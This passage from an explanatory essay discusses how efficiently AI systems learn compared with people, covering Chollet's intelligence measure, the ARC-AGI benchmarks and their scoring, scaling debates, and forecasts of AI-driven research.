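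Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never played the real game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It learned to predict the video that follows each action, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own predictions. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, but found a diamond in only 0.7% of the games. An earlier program trained on 270,000 hours of video rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 did far better with about a hundredth of the data, though it is still much less reliable than an experienced player.

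Hafner and colleagues also tested OOD generalisation by giving the world model video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but records of the players' actions from only one. In the other two, it achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement in prediction that a full set of action records brings. When they left out the video of one dimension as well, its predictions there were poor. The model could apply what it had learned about the controls in one dimension to another, but it needed video of the other dimension in its training data.

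Byrnes thinks comparisons with people should count imagined practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it could learn the rules from only 100 real games and imagine the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. People who replay a game in their heads pay little attention to their surroundings, so for them imagined practice takes the place of real experience.

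Whether to count imagined practice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A robotics company wants to limit real trials, because accidents are expensive and simulated trials use only computing time. Anyone who wants to know whether the brain has a better learning method should count both real and imagined practice. EfficientZero V2 imagines 32 states for every decision in its robot-control tasks, so its total experience is much larger than its real experience. Total experience is harder to count for people, because nobody knows how much the brain rehearses outside awareness. Byrnes thinks it implausible that this rehearsal runs orders of magnitude faster than real life.

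### What could explain the rest

Byrnes believes that the brain uses a learning algorithm that researchers have not yet discovered. As evidence, he notes that nobody can take a known general-purpose learning program, train it for the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone could, he argues, companies would do that, because it would be much easier than their present methods.

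One reply is that such a network might exist but be too big for a car's computer. Tesla's fourth-generation computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Byrnes rejects this explanation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, arguing that the brain contains at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which is far less than its synapse count suggests and would fit in the Tesla computer's memory.

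Gwern is sceptical that the brain has a better learning rule. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949, and none has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change. This is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, since researchers may not have tried the right rule yet.

The brain's size might also explain why people need less data. Patel assumes that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the number of synapses in the brain. But under the fitted scaling laws, if a model started with the best split of computation between parameters and training data, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data it needs by less than a factor of 10.

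Gwern proposes training a network with 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, chosen for variety and with repetition removed. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, would repeatedly rise to a very high value and fall again. Each rise would push the network out of the solution it had settled into, which Gwern calls "catapulting". This would eliminate solutions that depend on memorised details but might preserve a general rule.

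The idea builds on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, starts to solve new ones. Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models similarly learned the rule late. Gwern also thinks the idea would explain why people forget so much of what they read, because a brain that kept every detail would generalise worse. The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that the idea doesn't depend on this analogy with the brain.

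Nobody has tested catapulting at anything like the proposed scale, and Gwern rated it "unlikely" in a 2025 version of the essay. Gwern suggests testing it by training small models on arithmetic and measuring their error on the hardest 0.1% of problems. Catapulting should make that error fall along a steeper power law, even if the model does worse on ordinary problems at first. The Slowrun and Kim and colleagues' work also combine more parameters with heavy regularisation, and Gwern sees them as consistent with the idea. But Kim and colleagues' methods did not produce the steeper curve that Gwern expects.

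The brain may also do more computation for each example. For language models, the table below uses the same six operations per parameter per token as before. For the brain, it divides one rough estimate of lifetime computation, 3 × 10^23 operations, by 200 million words. For Byrnes's view that a single gaming graphics card could be enough, it assumes a card performing 10^14 operations a second and receiving 2,000 words an hour.

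| Learner | Operations per word or token |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 4 × 10^11 |
| Model with 5 trillion parameters, all in use | 3 × 10^13 |
| Gaming card at a human pace | 2 × 10^14 |
| Human brain | 1.5 × 10^15 |

By this estimate, the brain does about 3,600 times as much computation per word as Chinchilla did per token. Much of that computation must go to seeing and moving, and the estimate could be wrong by a large factor. But even Byrnes's gaming card would do over 400 times as much per word as Chinchilla did per token, because words reach a person so slowly. The Slowrun showed that existing methods do not use extra computation as well as the brain does, so a developer with as much computation per word as the brain would still need a better way to use it.

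## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

People needed far less practice than a program at Dubey and colleagues' video games, partly because they already knew about ladders and spikes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) proposed a definition of intelligence that accounts for such prior knowledge. A developer can make a system skilled at any fixed task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a chess program's strength may reflect little more than the effort put into chess. Chollet would instead measure how efficiently a system gains new skills.

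### The parts of the definition

For a single task, a simplified version of the definition is

efficiency = (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

A system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen range of tasks. (The full formula also weights the tasks and averages over different ways of training for them.)

Skill is the score on the task. Priors are the part of the solution that the system had before it started, and experience is the relevant information it gained through practice. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that the training cases do not supply. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training cases also solves the test, and approaches one as that rule becomes less useful. Chollet measures the last three quantities with algorithmic information theory, where the information in a solution is the length of the shortest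 program that produces it.

The lookup table does badly on this measure. If the test only repeats training cases, the generalisation difficulty is zero, so even a perfect score counts for nothing. On new cases, the table's skill is no better than chance. The definition also gives less credit to the straight line in the taxi example. That learner needed only two trips, but somebody had built in the assumption that fares are linear, which counts as a prior.

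Nobody can calculate the formula for a language model, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program and the model's priors include whatever it learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies the definition to the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure, and concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, and a test of efficient learning requires only this weaker claim.

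### Grid puzzles

Chollet designed his test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to hold priors and experience fixed, so that differences in skill reflect differences in efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

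In one simple puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines on a black background. In the second, the black cells inside closed outlines have turned yellow, while those inside outlines with a gap have stayed black, so the rule is to fill closed shapes. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one answer does not help with the next. People take about 30 seconds on average.

Making language models larger hardly raised their scores on these puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Then o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles.

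The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the competitions that ran alongside the earlier ARC benchmarks. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the leading technique was test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the example pairs of the puzzle it is about to solve. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first benchmark, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about five minutes.

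| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition entry with test-time training | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3, most computation | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
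| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

The 24% came from a small model that cost only $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A month later, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% and a system that repeatedly refined its answers at 54%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest figure and adds that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. One strong entry fitted an open model onto four modest graphics cards with no internet access. Its agents wrote and tested a program for each puzzle. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes its public leaderboard score of 87% to many small choices rather than any single one.

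Some of this skill may come from extensive training data rather than efficient learning, a distinction Chollet draws. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, train it on the solutions that pass a check, and repeat. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that millions of such puzzles could cover the range of possible tasks so densely that little remains to be worked out at test time. As evidence that this has happened, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as "green" in its reasoning. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had clearly trained on ARC material, but this does not show how much that training contributed to its score.

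Sample efficiency can be measured more cleanly in small models, because their developers can count all the training data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the example pairs of the test puzzles but not the answers. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Those scores are far below the best, but they may be better evidence of sample efficiency than a score of 90% from a model with an unknown amount of relevant training.

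### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reactions are no advantage. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

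*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test:

- exploration, or acting in order to obtain information
- modelling, or turning observations into a model that predicts what each action will do
- goal-setting, or working out what to aim for without instructions
- planning and execution, which includes changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to find out what the keys do, predict the patrols, recognise what counts as winning and plan a route.

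The designers allowed no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers. In Dubey and colleagues' experiments, hiding such clues slowed people down considerably. The designers also tried to make each game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder, use mostly different mechanics and are deliberately out of distribution relative to the public ones.

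### How action efficiency becomes a score

Action efficiency is how few actions an agent takes to complete an unfamiliar task, compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

(The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

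| Agent's actions compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| half as many | 115% (the maximum) |
| equal | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 44% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 4% |
| 10 times | 1% |

Squaring lowers the scores of agents that try everything until something works. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first accounts for a fifteenth of the game's score and the last for a third. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

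These rules make low scores hard to interpret. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and never solves the fourth gets 40%, although it has learned less of the game. Official runs also stop an agent that uses five times the human median number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the loss negligible because such a level would earn under 4% anyway. However, a stopped agent cannot try the later levels, which are worth more and which it might have completed efficiently.

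### The human baseline

For the baseline, the foundation invited about 500 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. It paid each participant roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize originally set the baseline for a level at the second-best player's action count. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation switched to the median action count among players who completed the level, because the old baseline partly measured luck. On at least one level, an early choice made without the necessary information could prevent a player from achieving the lowest action count. The foundation also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, because one weak level had been enough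 to pull down an otherwise excellent player's overall score. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The higher maximum means that a strong result on one level can make up for a weak result on another. A player who scores 115% on the first four of five levels can use 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game. A total of 100% therefore no longer strictly means that the player matched or beat the median on every level, although ARC Prize describes it that way.

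An average person would score well below 100%, although the foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize published the results of 342 attempts at the public games, and only 145 of them (42%) reached the end. In the game bp35, only 2 of 14 did, so the baseline for its final level comes from two people. Because the median excludes those who gave up, the baseline on hard levels describes unusually successful players and is a more demanding standard than the phrase "median person" suggests.

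### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, no frontier model reached 1% on the hidden games. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, although it solved nearly every problem in the esoteric programming languages with tools. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 began to rise quickly in July. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% soon afterwards. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a second setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2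 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, though users still complained of failures elsewhere.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
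| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal, who also reports that the winner of the year's open competition scored 72.56%. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Frieder's entry, which reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, did not update its model's parameters on the test games. Its agents recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they could consult later. But Frieder had designed the system for these games, so the score reflects human preparation as well as learning during the games.

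### What the second setup adds

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness carries the model's written reply over to the next turn, but not its hidden reasoning. The provider adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning and compresses long histories to fit in the prompt.

OpenAI had asked for these features before Astra existed. No frontier model had got past the first level of the game cd82 in the official setup, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder compared Sol's resulting benchmark score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is probably unfair, because OpenAI's figure seems to be for the easier public games. Sol scored 13.3% on those games in the official setup.

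The scores for Astra show how much the retained reasoning matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected scores with the adapter, but it mattered a great deal in the standard setup, where a little hidden reasoning was worse than none. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning reasons in its written reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the low standard scores mostly reflect forgetting between moves, not an inability to work out the rules. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, probably because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

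*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the gap. But the adapter only lets Astra keep and compress its own reasoning. It supplies no rules or strategies, so the model still has to work out each game.

Harnesses that supply a method are more of a problem. Zeng and colleagues report 99% on the public games with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% on the same games for Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's own agent system. Such gains may not carry over to other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

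The foundation now publishes both the standard and the adapter scores. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different providers are acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

### What Astra's efficiency shows

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI, because even a successful program might need much more exploration. Astra wrote itself notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game.

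This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience of them. But the score counts only experience within the game. Chollet's formula also includes Astra's pretraining in the denominator, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games that training included. The human players also brought years of experience, though far less text. The score doesn't count thinking either. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

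The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds the symbolic notes impressive but does not consider it known how robust the ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, will require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

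## Whether scaling alone yields general intelligence

The strong scaling hypothesis claims that enlarging present methods, with minor additions, is enough to reach general intelligence. GPT-3 scored 0% on the first ARC test in 2020, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the third in late 2026. Besides making models larger in those six years, developers added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training data written by other models, long hidden reasoning and software tools. The improvement seems to be good evidence for the hypothesis if all of these count as scaling, but if the term covers only larger pretraining, developers have largely moved on from the hypothesis.

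### What counts as scaling

| What may grow | What the hypothesis then claims | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | GPT-3's recipe is enough if it is large enough | Weak: GPT-4o still scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Also RLVR and synthetic data | Today's training recipe is enough | Large gains, mostly where answers are easy to check |
| Also computation at use, such as longer reasoning | Today's complete systems are enough | Larger gains still, including the ARC results |
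| Also any method that AI systems invent | Today's AI can find whatever is missing | Disputed, and very hard to refute |

The meaning of "present methods" also changes over time. RLVR was not one of those methods in 2020, so someone who believed in scaling then was defending a different claim from someone who believes in it now.

Progress has not come from scaling alone. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites estimates from early 2025 that the computation used for training grew fourfold each year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Over four years, these rates multiply computation by 256 and effective computation, which includes the gains from better algorithms, by about 20,000. Ord points out that these algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach each level of quality but did not change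 how steeply it rises from one level to the next.

In OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the formula, each of these increases should lower the loss by only 19%. But people found each new model much more useful than the last, so usefulness can grow faster than the loss falls. Ord thinks this is why companies kept paying for more computation.

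### The returns to reinforcement learning

Ord later made a similar estimate for reinforcement learning, based on charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Raising accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much computation when answering questions. Getting the same improvement from more reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training computation.

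Early on, this hardly mattered, because reinforcement learning was such a small part of the computation used in training. The table sets the computation for pretraining at 1. Each row has ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as the row before, which Ord estimates improves performance about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

| Reinforcement learning before and after | Total training cost before and after | Increase in total cost |
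|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 82% |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

By October 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were probably close to the third row. He estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post from November 2025, uses this figure to argue that continuing the trend is physically impossible, because it would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

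"Impossible" is too strong, because the calculation assumes the training method stays the same. If effective computation kept growing twelvefold a year, a millionfold increase would take about five and a half years, and better algorithms would supply almost half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That growth rate comes mainly from pretraining and may not apply to reinforcement learning. Ord's slopes also come from a few charts, some without numbers on their axes.

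Progress also did not slow noticeably in the following year. Ord's slopes could still be right, since better data, new methods and more computation at inference could all have made up the difference. But this does show that reinforcement learning's heavy computation requirements are not enough to stop progress.

### Variety as the source of general learning

Gwern argued for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules, given enough varied experience.

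The argument treats a large network as a collection of many small sub-models. Sub-models that memorise are the easiest to find, so they do best early in training, but Gwern thinks they fall behind when the data is large and varied. For example, there are a million ways to pair two numbers below 1,000 and ten billion ways to pair two numbers below 100,000, but the rule for carrying digits is the same for both. The space that the rule takes up could hold tens of thousands of memorised sums, but a network could not store every sum in a web-sized text, so eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the text well is one that can add.

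The table in the lookup-table argument has unlimited storage, while a network has a fixed number of parameters and has to compress. This difference partly answers the argument.

Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning itself, arguing that web text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning a general way to pick up tasks becomes easier than learning each one separately. That would explain why GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern also cites experiments with computer-generated game levels. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but programs trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

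Li and Webb's later experiments support the central step, since their small models learned a general rule once the vocabulary was too large for a shortcut. But training favours a general rule only where the data contains too many cases to memorise. In a subject with a few hundred examples, memorising stays easy however large the rest of the data is. Gwern's argument therefore predicts excellent generalisation in mathematics and code, which make up much of the training data, but provides less reason to expect it in rarely documented work. The argument also includes no estimate of how much data is enough. Gwern's more recent proposal for human-like data efficiency, "catapulting", changes how a network trains as well as its size.

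### Poor generalisation as a basic defect

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped start the race to scale. In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and called this a fundamental problem.

He was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests, yet had far less economic effect than those results suggested and made odd mistakes. A coding model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. One of his explanations is that developers choose tasks for reinforcement learning with the public tests in mind. If a model generalises poorly, training on those tasks raises its test scores without helping much elsewhere.

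Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. When Patel asked what the second student had, Sutskever said only that some people have "it", so the comparison describes the models' defect but doesn't explain it.

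He divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Scaling attracted companies because they knew they would get something for their money. Now that text is running out and computers are very large, he expects new ideas to matter more. He said that making everything 100 times larger would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything.

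Sutskever discussed value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets any feedback. With a value function, it can learn as soon as it recognises a dead end, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game is over. However, Sutskever thinks anything a value function can do is also possible without one, only more slowly. It would improve efficiency without removing the defect he considers most basic.

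Skill that a developer obtains by adding data also counts for little under Chollet's definition of intelligence. But Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is the kind of evidence that the definition requires, although ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence.

The November 2025 post goes much further than Sutskever and puts the chance of general intelligence by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. It argued partly that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That part of the case has failed, because within a year AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The post makes a better argument about adapting to change. Top StarCraft players may have learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, but AlphaStar could not adapt to them because its parameters were fixed.

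However, some language models can now improve with practice while their parameters stay fixed. Epoch AI, a research group, has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times in a row. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over the ten games, while earlier models hardly improved at all. Results from one board game can't establish how well models adapt at work.

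### Putting the work into the training data

A model may be able to do most jobs without generalising well. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel observes that most of what an accountant or analyst does is common, so a developer can collect examples and train on them. Doing so widens P until it covers Q.

Teaching a model a skill takes far more practice than a person needs, but a company can spread the cost over every later use. If the training costs $100 million and customers use the skill ten billion times, it costs one cent per use. It would not be worth training a human programmer who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become competent, because that cost would be spread over only one person's work.

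Patel argues that recent progress comes mainly from data, noting that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He reasons that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't see its training tricks. This is suggestive, although published research and staff who change employers also help competitors catch up.

The approach works less well for tasks that nobody can predict or record. Patel thinks that even software engineers deal daily with problems far from the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The November 2025 post gives psychotherapy as an example of missing data, because privacy rules leave so few recordings of sessions that even professors have trouble finding material for their students.

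Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees. These jobs are hard to grade automatically and depend on a lot of context, so developers have had less opportunity to train models for them. But the results can't show whether the models fell short because they lacked training data or because the jobs are difficult.

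If Patel's argument is right, AI could do most current work without being generally intelligent in Chollet's sense, but it would still need new data for new kinds of work.

### Letting AI find a better learning algorithm

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that current models need far too much data to learn every job. It argues that they need to master only one job, AI research, and can then invent a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

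The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm works for both games. The transformer was developed for text and now handles images and sound too. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for string theory. So if AI systems found an efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, Forethought expects it to work on physical ones too.

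All three examples are famous successes, and algorithms that failed to transfer are easily forgotten. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the training method that did best at recognising kitchen activities came last on motor faults. As a sensible safeguard, Forethought suggests developing an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding, and testing it on very different ones, such as the game World of Warcraft or accounting software. This amounts to an OOD test for algorithms and, like any OOD test, gives direct evidence only about tasks similar to those tested.

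With such an algorithm, gathering the remaining data could be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, a model would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Companies might refuse to share their data, but Forethought expects competition to make them more willing.

Forethought also describes a problem it calls the paradigm tax. A model understands the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that needs many examples will be worse at using its own invention than at using the old method. The model could write the missing material itself, at some expense. A related problem is that developers now improve the quality of their data largely by hiring experts, which won't help once the models are better than the experts.

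Forethought thinks these costs would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. Its reasoning uses a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling in efficiency doubles the research done per month, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took six, using invented values of r.

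| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| r = 1.5, every step 50% slower | 9.0 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| r = 0.75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

A constant handicap delays every step but still lets the steps get shorter, whereas halving r makes them longer. Forethought concedes that r could be halved, because some improvements to algorithms help only when developers also train larger models. If fixing the amount of computation would halve the rate of progress, r is half as large, which could well prevent the acceleration. Forethought classes this as a shortage of computation rather than data, but that makes little difference to the question of whether AI can escape the limits of present methods.

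The plan also requires models to do original research before they can generalise like people. Forethought admits that a shortage of data could significantly delay this first step, because little existing data shows good research judgement.

### What the mathematical proofs show

Mathematics is the best evidence that present methods can produce something new. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. This is one of hundreds of important new results.

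These proofs could not have been in any training data, but models train on an enormous amount of other mathematics, and developers use mathematics heavily in RLVR. Patel describes much of the work as connecting known ideas from different areas. In terms of the earlier symbol experiments, the models combined familiar rules in a new way.

A reliable way to check answers also lets a system benefit from rare successes. If one attempt in 10,000 works, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success, and 50,000 have a 99% chance. A proof checker can pick out the correct proof, which somebody would otherwise have to find among thousands of failures. We can't tell from the 88 hours how much search took place, because that depends on how many computers worked in parallel.

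Still, search can't be the whole explanation. A proof with 1,000 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10^1,000 possible versions, so a model must already be very good at choosing which steps to try. That ability has to extend to problems nobody had solved, which is real generalisation within mathematics.

Ord sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that AI's successes are mostly proofs and counterexamples, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Both are right, because the results show that a system can go far beyond its training examples when somebody has stated the problem precisely, but provide little evidence about whether it can choose the problem itself.

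### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI research is a more direct test of Forethought's plan. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight new, unpublished problems typical of research at the leading AI companies. Each model decides what to try, and the same coding agent carries out the experiments for every model. Each run can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

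The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, a score that took an expert the full 40 hours would take Opus about 17. For the leading models, the ratio has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

TasteVal limits computation, so brute-force search cannot explain the result. But models' final scores in a run show no such acceleration, and are still doubling only every 14.6 months. Models seem to be reaching a good result sooner without getting much further. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, an average of three per problem, so the best of them was not necessarily among the best in the world. The models also received a fixed problem and a score to improve.

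Epoch AI gave models more freedom in a test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were asked to invent a training technique better than a strong existing one. Their techniques were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was not in either model's training data, and neither model had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about 75 times the limit in TasteVal.

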